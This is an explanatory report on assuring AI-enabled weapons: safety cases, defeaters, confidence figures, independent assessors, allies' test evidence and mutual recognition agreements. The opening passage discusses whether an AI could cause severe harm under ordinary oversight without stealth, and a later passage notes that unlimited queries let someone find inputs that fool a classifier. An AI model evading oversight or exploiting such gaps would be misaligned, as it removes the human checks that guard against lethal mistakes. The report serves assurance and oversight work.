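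Google DeepMind's argument depended on the premise that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

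The Knight Capital loss is a poor counterexample because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike failure is enough, because a single case refutes a claim that something cannot happen. It shows that ordinary oversight can let through a disastrous change, but because it was an accident, it does not show that a hostile AI could do the same on purpose.

### Check what the evidence is worth

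Some checks on evidence are clerical. An assessor of the interceptor should confirm that the weapon contains the tested weights, draw a random sample of test tracks and inspect the labels, and ask for the results of failed attempts. It is harder to judge how strongly a genuine result supports the claim. One approach is to compare how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

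odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose an assessor thinks the interceptor's classifier has a 50 per cent chance of meeting its limit, and a good classifier passes the test 99 per cent of the time. If a bad one passes only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the classifier is good to 95 per cent. But if the test tracks closely resemble the training data, a bad classifier might pass 60 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the probability to only 62 per cent, even though the test report would look the same.

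Barrett and colleagues tried this approach but gave their results in words, because the probabilities were subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. Two reviewers did not find the exercise's outputs useful, but they found it useful for making them think about the evidence, which is probably the right use for it.

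### Look for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, "unless" there is unexpected turbulence higher up. An assessor can look for defeaters by adding "unless" to each claim in a case and completing the sentence. For example, a case might claim that the monitor catches 99 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, unless fog blinds both, or that the operator has time to veto, unless 30 objects slow the display.

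Reading the developers' analysis first makes it harder to think of anything they missed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, individually and then as a group, before comparing their findings with the developers'. Two of the reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters (reasons it might fail), then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. One challenged the reliance on human oversight, because an AI may produce more output than people can realistically review.

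Two assessors who search the same case separately can estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's defeaters, so the second's 15 are perhaps half of all that exist, which would make 30. Together they have found 25, leaving about five. The number missed is probably higher, because both assessors will tend to find the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones.

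Teams often record defeaters too vaguely for anyone to act on. Some in the published literature amount to "unless it doesn't work", as Gohar and colleagues put it. After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters and turned them into a card with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the invented interceptor might read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
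| What | Claim: the classifier mistakes no more than 1 crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. Doubt: the team used transponder signals to find and label its test tracks, so aircraft without transponders are missing |
| Why | If 400 of the 20,000 aircraft a year have no transponder and the classifier mistakes 1 in 20 of them, these mistakes alone use up the 20 allowed each year |
| Who | An air traffic controller at the base raised the doubt |
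| When | Mostly at weekends, when gliders fly |
| Where | The classifier's test data; bases near gliding clubs |
| How | Observers identify aircraft without transponders, and testers repeat the test. Until then, an operator must approve every launch against an object with no signal |
| Status | Open; the base commander reviews it every month |

In Gohar and colleagues' own example, a drone combines radar, a camera and position broadcasts to avoid other aircraft. The argument relied on several sensors making detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing near the sun, would reduce glare but would not fix bad calibration or radar clutter. The card also describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, although a delay between 1.5 and two seconds would be within it. An assessor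 can spot such problems because the card puts the doubt, the measurement and the remedy side by side.

The cards are new, and the researchers have not yet tested them with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its list with trivial doubts it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. An assessor should therefore pay little attention to how many defeaters a team has closed, and ask which open one would do the most damage if true.

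### The dispute over confidence numbers

Some engineers want to give officials a single figure for confidence in the top claim. They can calculate it in two simple ways. In the "sum of doubts" method, they add up the doubt about every supporting claim, which gives the largest possible overall doubt. In the product method, they multiply the confidence in each claim, which assumes that the doubts are independent.

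*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both methods to a small part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the overall claim, the researchers needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components:

7 × 0.7% = 4.9% doubt, or 0.993⁷ = 95.2% confidence

The invented interceptor's top claim also rests on seven supporting claims. If the team is 95 per cent confident in each, its overall confidence is 70 per cent by the product method and could be as low as 65 per cent by the other method. The remaining 30 per cent in the first case is the chance that something in the argument is wrong, not the chance of hitting an aircraft. If something is wrong, the true accident rate might be slightly or far higher than the limit.

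Reaching 99.3 per cent confidence is easy for some claims and impossible for others. The classifier would have to handle 4,960 test tracks without a mistake instead of 2,995, which would take about five more weeks of traffic. But no amount of traffic can make anyone 99.3 per cent sure that the hazard analysis was complete.

Opponents object that confidence figures are guesses, and Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate them to create an illusion of rigour. Barrett and colleagues did not calculate one for Google DeepMind's case, reasoning that a confidence figure is most useful once the argument is sound. Calculating the figures does expose the common mistake of assuming that a conclusion is very likely because each of the seven claims it depends on is "very likely". It is also worth doing to find the weakest claim. An official should not approve a weapon on the basis that its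 score passed 95 per cent, since the team can usually raise the score by being more optimistic about whatever nobody can measure.

### Paper safety

The general objection to safety cases is that they reward people for arguing that a system is safe. A team told to support the claim "the interceptor is acceptably safe" will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling. They were long, and the consultants who wrote them might never have seen the aircraft. Some included charts in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and the complexity of these charts gave readers false comfort.

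Auditors often missed the problem because they checked procedures. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of the interceptor could likewise confirm that the team held every meeting and signed every form, yet fail to notice that the test data contain no gliders.

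Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, suggested replacing the claim that "the system is safe" with the claim that "the risks are controlled", and concentrating on the decisions officials have to make. A new name or a more modest claim will not help much if everyone involved still wants the same answer. Paying a separate team to write the counter-case and giving both documents to the duty holder would probably be more effective.

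Haddon-Cave's defence of safety cases is an expert's judgement, not a comparison of accident rates. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, which is plausible because the hazard was already on BAE's list. Barrett and colleagues provide evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in an argument once its developers publish it. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method they used, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

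It is difficult to use accident rates to test whether written safety arguments help, because serious accidents are rare and many other things affect how often they happen. An easier test would be to plant known faults in several projects' evidence, then compare how many faults assessors find with and without a written argument.

### Who should assess the case

Everyone who could assess a safety case has either an interest in the result or limited access to the evidence:

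| Assessor | Advantage | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Has the data, the weights and the failed tests | Gets paid when the buyer accepts the system |
| Buyer | Knows the base, the crews and the threat | Wants the weapon in service on time |
| Regulator | Can refuse approval and compare projects | May lack specialists and rely on the project's documents |
| Third party | Has no direct stake in the project | May depend on the supplier or buyer for fees and access |

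*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) favours third-party assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest, and defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That definition is too weak for weapons, since it could include a colleague from the next department. Even QinetiQ, a separate company, failed as an independent adviser on the Nimrod. Organisational separation matters less than who chooses and pays the assessor, whether the assessor can see the raw evidence, and whether the report goes directly to the duty holder. Assessors should also not lose the next contract for refusing approval.

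Kim and colleagues' method includes interviews with everyone from leaders to users, and a rubric for rating each stage of the work. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but neither tool faced an adversary or was capable of lethal force.

Assessors have particular trouble getting access to a learned component when it comes from a subcontractor. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a single case written jointly by supplier, manufacturer and operator, and considers letting suppliers hide the internal details of their part to protect trade secrets. For a weapon, an assessor with the right clearance should be able to see those details, even if the other companies cannot. The same workshop report raises the problem of finding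 objective criteria that lead different auditors to the same verdict. A ministry could measure how well auditors agree by giving the same case to two teams and comparing their verdicts.

### Third-party assurance in British defence

In October 2025, minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that British policy requires the same level of assurance from AI the defence ministry buys as from AI it builds (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). That requirement is hard to meet if the supplier controls the evidence. CETaS (2024), the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, listed opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of using outside suppliers for national security.

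In that study's policy brief, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed using an assurance case to collect the evidence on whether a system is suitable for deployment. They warned that assessment can become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer's scrutiny is weak, as it did with the Nimrod. A later briefing paper by CETaS and Imperial College London found that AI assurance services were in limited supply and demand. A ministry that wants independent assessors may therefore have to pay for enough steady work that companies train them.

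The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since opened the AI Model Arena, which tests suppliers' models. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* gives March 2026 as the launch date. A pre-launch blog post by amahmud describes plans to assess performance, reliability, robustness and security against JSP 936, the ministry's AI policy, for up to 100 suppliers at once. The testing company Advai and a government investment fund helped develop the Arena.

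Common tests would let buyers compare products without relying on suppliers' own figures. But when many products are tested, some can pass by luck, just as when many versions of one network are tested, so the buyer should retest the winners on new data from its own bases. Even then, the Arena's results would support only claims about the model, not those about the monitor or the operator.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the requirements of JSP 936 and identifies eight areas where the policy is hard to apply. These include judging whether evidence and arguments are adequate, managing evidence, human interaction with AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a partly machine-written summary. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the policy is a sound foundation but that projects need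 better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Their list is useful for anticipating difficulties, but it cannot show how often they occur because the review covered the requirements and not a sample of projects.

### When the supplier says the model is not ready

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said that current AI systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon disagreed, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British trade body techUK. The article says the US military faced losing a system it used across its operations, with no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate it.

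A supplier usually gains when a buyer accepts its product, so its warning against using the product deserves serious attention. The warning is not conclusive, because the supplier may also want to avoid blame for deaths, and the buyer may know more about how it intends to use the model. The Pentagon had its own interest in keeping a tool it had come to depend on.

techUK's guest author calls the episode an assurance failure because the two sides had no shared basis for resolving their disagreement. That is largely right, although the Pentagon does have testers and can measure a model's outputs without seeing its weights. "Not reliable enough for autonomous weapons" is also too broad a claim to test. Choosing targets in a city and steering an interceptor towards a drone that an operator has selected are different tasks, with different tolerable error rates. Tests could establish how often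 a model fails at one of these tasks under stated conditions. They could not establish how many failures are acceptable, or whether the supplier or the government should decide. A contract can settle who decides, and it should do so before the armed forces come to depend on the model.

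## Work out what an ally's test results show about your own use

Governments often buy or borrow weapons that an ally has already tested. Repeating every test would be slow and expensive, especially for a learned component that changes several times a year. But the ally tested the weapon for its own bases, crews and enemies, so the new user has to work out which results apply to its own use.

### Why a pass in one country may not be a pass in another

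Suppose Country A has tested the hypothetical base-defence interceptor and Country B wants to use it. Differences in weather and terrain mostly affect the classifier, which may do well over desert and badly over forest, while differences in friendly equipment mostly affect the monitor. If the monitor reads a transponder signal that A's military aircraft send and B's do not, it loses one of its best ways to catch a mistake. Missing identification codes contributed to the Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003.

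Training and rules of engagement affect how often operators veto a wrongful engagement. A's crews may have to call air traffic control before they let a launch go ahead, while B's may not. If B's crews fail to veto 1 wrongful engagement in 5 instead of 1 in 20, the interceptor will wrongly engage an aircraft once in 25 years instead of once in 100, even if the machine performs identically. B may also have signed treaties that A has not, so B's lawyers cannot simply adopt A's legal approval.

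Evidence from A is most likely to hold in B when it concerns only the software. For example, a proof that a veto always blocks a launch is as valid in B as in A if B's launchers run the same software.

### Reweight the results by condition

Suppose the classifier mistakes 0.05 per cent of crewed aircraft tracks for drones in clear air and 0.5 per cent in haze. Its overall error rate depends on how often each condition occurs:

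overall rate = (share of tracks in clear air × rate in clear air) + (share in haze × rate in haze)

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tracks in haze | 10% | 40% |
| Contribution from clear air | 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.045% | 0.6 × 0.05% = 0.03% |
| Contribution from haze | 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.05% | 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2% |
| Overall error rate | 0.095% | 0.23% |
| Result against a limit of 0.1% | Pass | Fail |

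With 20,000 tracks a year, the same network would make 19 dangerous mistakes in A and 46 in B.

B can do this calculation only if A shares its results by condition. Suppose A discloses only its overall error rate and the share of its tests that were in haze. If all A's mistakes happened in clear air, B's rate would be 0.06 per cent and the classifier would pass easily. If they all happened in haze, B's rate would be 0.38 per cent. A would have passed in either case, so B can't tell from that pass which rate to expect.

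B can also use the separate rates to decide what to do. To meet the limit, B needs to cut the error rate in haze to 0.175 per cent or less, about a third of the present rate. Retraining might achieve that, but A's clear-air results would not apply to the retrained network. B could instead keep the tested network and disarm the interceptor in haze, which would leave the base relying on other defences for much of the year.

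B depends most on the haze figure, which A probably knows least well because so few of its tracks are hazy. If A's figure comes from 10 mistakes in 2,000 hazy tracks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.92 per cent. Even if the clear-air rate is exact, B's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.40 per cent. B fails throughout that range, but in a closer case it would need its own tests in haze.

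The calculation also assumes that hazy tracks are alike in both countries. A's haze may be desert dust and B's sea mist, or A's hazy tracks may be mostly airliners and B's mostly gliders. B can guard against this by asking for results broken down by measured visibility and aircraft type, though each figure will then be based on fewer tracks.

Reweighting doesn't work for conditions that A never tested. Suppose 1 per cent of B's tracks are in snow and none of A's are. If the classifier gets more than 1 in 10 of the snow tracks wrong, it will exceed B's limit even if it is perfect in all other weather, and A's results can't rule that out. B has to test in snow itself or exclude snow from its operational design domain.

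### What the ally should send

B therefore needs much more than a certificate. A useful evidence package would contain eight things:

| Item | What B can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Confirm that its own interceptors contain the weights A tested, stored with the same number of digits |
| Intended use | Notice, for example, that A approved the interceptor only with an operator on duty |
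| Operational design domain | List the conditions at its own bases that A's evidence does not cover |
| Description of the data | Check where, when and with which sensors A recorded the tracks, and who labelled them |
| Results by condition | Reweight them, using the numbers of tracks and mistakes as well as the percentages |
| Known failures | Find out whether the same situations are more common at home |
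| Assumptions | Check each one, such as which transponders friendly aircraft carry |
| Open defeaters | Decide whether to accept doubts that A accepted |

The version matters because rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests, as the US Department of Defense warns. The description of the data matters because two countries can use the same word differently. If A counts microlights as light aircraft and B does not, B will misread A's results for both types. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) studies how allies can train models together and lists differences in labelling, data quality and trust among the obstacles.

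A will probably be most reluctant to share the known failures and open defeaters, since they could embarrass its supplier and help an enemy. They are also the hardest for B to discover alone. B should be wary of a package that has neither.

### Share less than everything

A has good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could use a table of missed drones by weather to choose when to attack. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that allies cooperate on testing but acknowledges that exchanging data is sensitive. A can share some of the evidence in several ways.

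B could keep a sealed set of tracks from its own bases and run A's classifier on them, using a locked copy from A that returns labels without revealing the weights. This test gives B the strongest evidence, because the tracks come from its own weather and traffic and need no reweighting. But anyone with unlimited queries can search for pictures that fool the classifier, or train an imitation on its labels, so A would want to limit the number of runs. B also has to decide how much to tell A about the failures. If A's developers see the tracks their classifier got wrong, B will need new ones for the next test.

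Under testing as a service, A keeps the classifier in its own laboratory and runs the tests that B requests. The classifier's weights stay secret, but B has to reveal what it is worried about and trust that A tested the version it is selling.

B might send only its mix of weather and get back a single figure, 0.23 per cent. That seems to hide the results by condition, but it does not if B also knows that A's rate is 0.095 per cent with 10 per cent haze. Raising the share of haze by 30 percentage points added 0.135 points to the error rate, so the rates in haze and clear air must differ by:

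0.135 / 0.3 = 0.45 percentage points

From that, B can work out that the rates are 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. With more conditions, B would need roughly one answer for each, so A should keep count of the questions.

The option that discloses least is a summary from an assessor whom both countries trust. The assessor sees everything and signs a short statement, such as "the error rate in haze is below 0.6 per cent, based on at least 3,000 tracks". B cannot reweight the results for a condition that the statement omits, or search the evidence for defeaters itself. B also depends on the assessor's diligence, which the Nimrod's independent adviser lacked. B should at least write the questions that the assessor will answer before the assessment starts.

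Ukraine is an example of an ally that lets others use its data while keeping them in its own system. On 24 August 2026 it agreed to let Britain use Avengers AI Labs, a defence ministry platform with about 5 million battlefield images and video frames, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Up to 12 British companies can train models there, but the data cannot leave Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The companies have to trust a foreign ministry's platform with their models.

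Few countries could collect such data themselves, but the data come from Ukraine. The first technology from the partnership is due to protect a British defence site from protesters and people gathering intelligence. A high score on tanks and attack drones in Ukraine would be poor evidence of how well a system recognises protesters in Britain. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on the data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Britain could not reweight that figure without the results for each type of target and kind of weather, and it would also need the false alarm rate.

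Ukraine's own companies have a similar platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which is closer to what the interceptor's builders would need. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that it holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather. If those images are labelled by weather, developers could use them to produce separate results for each weather condition.

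### What the AUKUS trials tested

Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS partnership, have been swapping learned components since 2023. Their published accounts describe tests of whether the components work on one another's equipment, but contain almost nothing about how often the components make dangerous mistakes.

The first trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. The three countries' teams built joint models for recognising military vehicles, flew them on British and Australian drones, and retrained them in flight, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). They added new targets and immediately shared the updated models. The ministry says the teams applied "test and evaluation processes" but gives no error rates.

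A trial in South Australia later that year, called TORVICE, came closer to a safety test. Australian scientists attacked the navigation, optical sensors and electronics of unarmed British and American ground vehicles, according to the US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) says the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected. Safety partly depends on this resilience, but a vehicle could do both and still mistake a civilian lorry for a target. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* says the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities, but does not list any that the scientists found.

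In 2024 the partners took their Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technology (RAAIT) trials to a large US Army exercise. A British drone located opposing forces, another drone confirmed the sighting, and an Australian drone made a simulated strike after a human "AI officer" checked the information, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the three countries could now use any combination of one another's datasets, models, algorithms and platforms.

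That flexibility makes assurance harder. If each country contributes just one dataset, one model design and one type of drone, there are 27 combinations. A good result for one combination may not hold for another, as the German experiment with two thermal cameras showed.

Sablon also said the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt to unexpected threats in less than ten hours. The computing can easily be done in that time, but it may be too short to gather enough test evidence. About 23 crewed aircraft pass the invented base in ten hours. If a retrained classifier got all 23 right, testers could rule out only error rates above about 12 per cent. They could also rerun old recordings, but those would not include a threat that had just appeared.

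Models have also moved between crewed aircraft. British algorithms processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft in 2023, according to the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023). In July 2025 the AUKUS partners put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to search for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence describes these as quicker than human operators alone, but that doesn't show how often they raise false alarms.

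The latest trial in the AI series, in March 2026, went somewhat further. Soldiers flew up to six drones at a time over woodland on Salisbury Plain, in almost constant rain, and finished with assessed missions that tested the operators' effectiveness and the technology's limits, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The results would be useful if the partners shared them separately for each test condition, though results from wet English woodland would still reveal little about performance in Australia's dry interior. The three countries also had to agree on what a swarm may do, which the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) calls a key part of the experiment. Otherwise, a swarm that obeyed one country's rules could break another's.

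The governments may have measured error rates and reasonably kept them secret, but outsiders cannot treat the trials as evidence that the components are safe. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), by Bryce Barros for the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the partners should judge success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time taken to field a capability, instead of by the number of demonstrations. Measuring performance would help with assurance if the requirements include limits on dangerous mistakes, but measuring fielding time alone would reward partners for testing less.

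Interoperability still helps safety because it makes shared testing much easier. If A's classifier already runs on B's computers, B can try it on sealed tracks without months of engineering. The partners also planned to develop a common test environment in 2026 for simulating operations, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026). It would be a good place to keep sealed tests from each country.

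The British Army wants next year's experiment to be much bigger, with virtual drones flying alongside real ones. The partners could use part of it to fly one model on all three countries' drones over the same vehicles and count its mistakes in each kind of weather before anyone retrains it.

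## Agree to accept other governments' assurance

Country B can work out what Country A's tests show about the hypothetical base-defence interceptor, but it would have to repeat this work for every purchase and every new version. Governments can avoid some of it by agreeing in advance what assurance they will accept from one another, which is called mutual recognition. Military aviation authorities and computer security agencies have done this for years, but no published agreement appears to oblige one government to accept another's safety evidence for learned components.

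### How much to accept

Governments can agree on very little or a great deal. In this table, the commitments grow from top to bottom, and each is hard to make without the ones above it:

| What the governments agree to share or accept | What each one gives up | What each one saves |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Some of its own definitions | Time spent working out what an ally's figures mean |
| Common methods | Some freedom to test in its own way | Repeating tests just to make results comparable |
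| Access to one another's test sites | Range time, and some secrecy about what it tests abroad | Building its own desert, Arctic or jamming range |
| Test results | The chance to choose the scenarios and watch the tests | Repeating the tests |
| Assessments | Its own judgement on whether the evidence is enough | Paying its own assessors to examine the safety case |
| Certificates | The power to turn down a system that an ally has approved | Most of the approval process |

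If B accepted A's test results for the hypothetical interceptor's classifier, it could avoid about eight weeks of collecting aircraft tracks. Accepting A's certificate would save far more, but in B's hazier air the classifier would make more than twice as many dangerous mistakes as B allows.

B can treat each part of the weapon differently. It could accept A's certificate for the launcher's software, accept A's test results for the classifier but reweight them, and test its own operators from scratch. That would be more useful than arguing about whether to accept A's assurance for the whole interceptor.

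### What military aviation authorities accept

In November 2008, 26 members of the European Defence Agency agreed to set up the Military Airworthiness Authorities (MAWA) Forum, following a British proposal, according to Aerospace's *Harmonising Military Airworthiness* (2015). The forum wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, a common set of rules that countries can adopt in their own regulations.

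Common rules were not enough for authorities to accept one another's approvals automatically. The MAWA Forum's *EMAD R Recognition Process* (2025) warns that an authority that takes another's work at face value may accept a product below its own standards. It recommends that authorities compare their systems first. One authority answers a questionnaire, based on civil aviation manuals, about its legal powers, inspections, oversight of manufacturers and aircraft certification. The other looks for differences from its own system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate of recognition.

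That certificate alone does not allow anyone to reuse an approval, because the two authorities must also agree which aircraft, products or suppliers the recognition covers. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) explains that, in Britain, the project's own airworthiness staff must still understand and assess the foreign authority's work and deal with any differences that create a risk. Recognition can also lapse. An MAA list from 2023 shows that Britain's recognition of the French authority, which began in November 2019, was due to expire in October 2024, a date that included a 12-month extension.

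The authorities could trust one another because they already shared much of civil aviation's vocabulary and many of its safety goals, and were willing to show one another how they worked. The MAA reports that NATO and the air forces of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) base their recognition processes on this method. The UAE Military Airworthiness Authority's *UAEMAD R Recognition Process* (2023) also started from the European version.

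The method takes three or four days and does not assess whether the other authority's certification rules are adequate, which the MAWA Forum says would take months. Skipping that assessment is reasonable for conventional aircraft, because engineers have tested and corrected the rules over decades. Nobody has comparable experience with learned components, so this omission matters for them. The MAA itself cannot yet prescribe how to certify them without other safeguards, so a foreign authority would learn little from confirming that the MAA follows its own procedures.

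Still, recognising an authority has an advantage over recognising a product, because a judgement about how well the authority handles retraining could stay valid through many versions of a network. A certificate for one set of weights would soon be out of date. The forum suggests reviewing each recognition every four years, and a project with four releases a year would replace its network 16 times between reviews. The forum could therefore add questions about learned components to its questionnaire, such as whether the authority keeps its own sealed test data, whether it sees failed tests, and how much retraining makes it reopen an approval.

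### NATO's standard for uncrewed aircraft

NATO has also agreed on airworthiness requirements for the aircraft themselves. STANAG 4671 covers fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms at take-off and regularly share airspace with other traffic. If one member certifies that an aircraft complies, other members that have adopted the standard should be able to approve it for their own airspace more quickly. The standard is adapted from civil rules for small aeroplanes, so engineers already knew how to check structures, engines and controls against most of the requirements.

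A certificate under this standard would be almost no help with the invented interceptor's classifier. The first edition, from 2009, excludes weapons release and any flight that does not follow a set profile or that the crew cannot predict. A small interceptor would probably also be too light for the standard to apply. An ally could use the standard to check that a larger drone is structurally sound, but it would need separate evidence that the drone can recognise a helicopter.

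### Why security agencies lowered their limit

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates. This is the largest commitment in the table above.

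They do not accept every certificate, however. The standard has seven assurance levels, and evaluators examine a product more closely at each higher level. Members used to recognise evaluations up to level 4, according to the evaluation company atsec (2012). In September 2012, the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) proposed recognising evaluations only up to level 2 unless they followed a collaborative protection profile. This is a set of security requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product. All the members supported the profiles, but two objected to the level 2 limit. A revised arrangement adopted the limit in 2014.

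The committee wanted evaluation results to be repeatable and comparable. The Japanese text of the statement, published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), allows a profile to go above level 2, up to level 4, only if its authors can show that different national schemes can reproduce the evaluation. This condition makes sense because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement. Two laboratories will usually agree on whether a password screen works but may disagree on whether a skilled attacker could get round it.

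atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) gives a blunter explanation, that some governments had apparently stopped trusting other countries' certificates at the higher levels. In a later post, atsec (2013) blamed the arrangement for not specifying how competent laboratories and national schemes had to be, and for not supervising them well enough to get comparable results. The company sells evaluations, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the committee's emphasis on comparable results makes its explanation plausible. Replacing trust with detailed profiles was also slow. Almost a year after the committee's statement, atsec found 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, and none of them was collaborative.

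Governments would find it even harder to get comparable results for learned components. Suppose the invented classifier mistakes 1 crewed aircraft in 2,000 for a drone, half the permitted rate. Two laboratories each test it on 10,000 tracks of their own and accept up to four mistakes. Each can expect about five mistakes, so each has a 44 per cent chance of passing the classifier. The chance that one passes it and the other fails it is:

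2 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 49%

Both laboratories could be competent and still disagree, so they should compare the numbers of mistakes as well as the verdicts. They need larger tests to agree on borderline cases. They will disagree even more often if one has less clear tracks than the other.

A supplier could also exploit mutual recognition by applying in several countries. If a bad classifier has a 5 per cent chance of passing in each country, a supplier that tries five countries has a 23 per cent chance of at least one pass. Every member would have to accept a pass from any one of them. Members could prevent this by registering each test before it starts and telling one another about failures.

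Members should also test one another's laboratories before accepting any results. They could send every laboratory the same few classifiers, some with planted faults, such as mistaking gliders for drones at dusk. A laboratory that missed faults the others found would have to improve before other members accepted its results.

The arrangement also has a useful kind of membership for small countries. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, meaning it accepts certificates but does not issue them. A country that buys interceptors but has no laboratory could join a similar arrangement for learned components, as long as it could check whether the tests covered its weather and traffic.

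### Sharing test sites

The United States has a network of International Test and Evaluation agreements, which mainly help allies test equipment at one another's sites. A general agreement with a country sets the terms, and separate arrangements cover particular tests. A visiting country can pay for each test, so the partners do not have to finance a joint site. CSET reported in 2021 that no other kind of international agreement offered this flexibility. The agreements also allow staff from one country to work at another's sites and give governments a legal way to exchange test data.

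The network has grown since CSET counted 11 countries with bilateral agreements and noted that, in the Indo-Pacific, only Australia and New Zealand could use it. Japan signed a memorandum in March 2024 that runs until 2049, according to *International Test and Evaluation Program*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The Multinational Test and Evaluation Program consists of the Five Eyes countries. A transatlantic version, still under negotiation when CSET wrote, now links the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and DOT&E has reported that other NATO members may join.

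DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 34 arrangements in effect during the year to September 2025. Most concern conventional equipment, such as chemical protection suits, rifles and the F-35 fighter. Three concern tests of autonomous vehicles:

| Partner | What the partners do | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The US Army lends instruments and software, which Germany uses to standardise its tests of autonomous robotic vehicles | October 2026 |
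| Germany | A working group harmonises test instruments and requirements, and exchanges reports on test problems | April 2028 |
| Italy | A working group exchanges test procedures for uncrewed vehicles, including armed autonomous ones | January 2030 |

These arrangements are a useful start on common methods. But the published descriptions do not specify what evidence a learned component needs or require either partner to accept the other's results. The loan to Germany also ended two months ago, unless the partners have extended it again.

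The United States' arrangement for testing the F-35 with Australia and Britain, which runs until October 2033, is a better model. The three countries evaluate the aircraft together, share test reports and try to avoid paying for the same test twice. Each can trust the results more easily because it helped to produce them. Countries A and B could test the hypothetical interceptor in the same way. B would supply tracks recorded in haze on its own territory, send testers to A's range and help to choose the scenarios.

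All five members of the multinational programme also belong to a working group on the cybersecurity of coalition missions and weapons, which runs until December 2027. CSET suggested using such groups to study attacks on AI, including attacks that exploit weaknesses in how allies operate together. An existing group could start this work sooner than governments could negotiate a new agreement.

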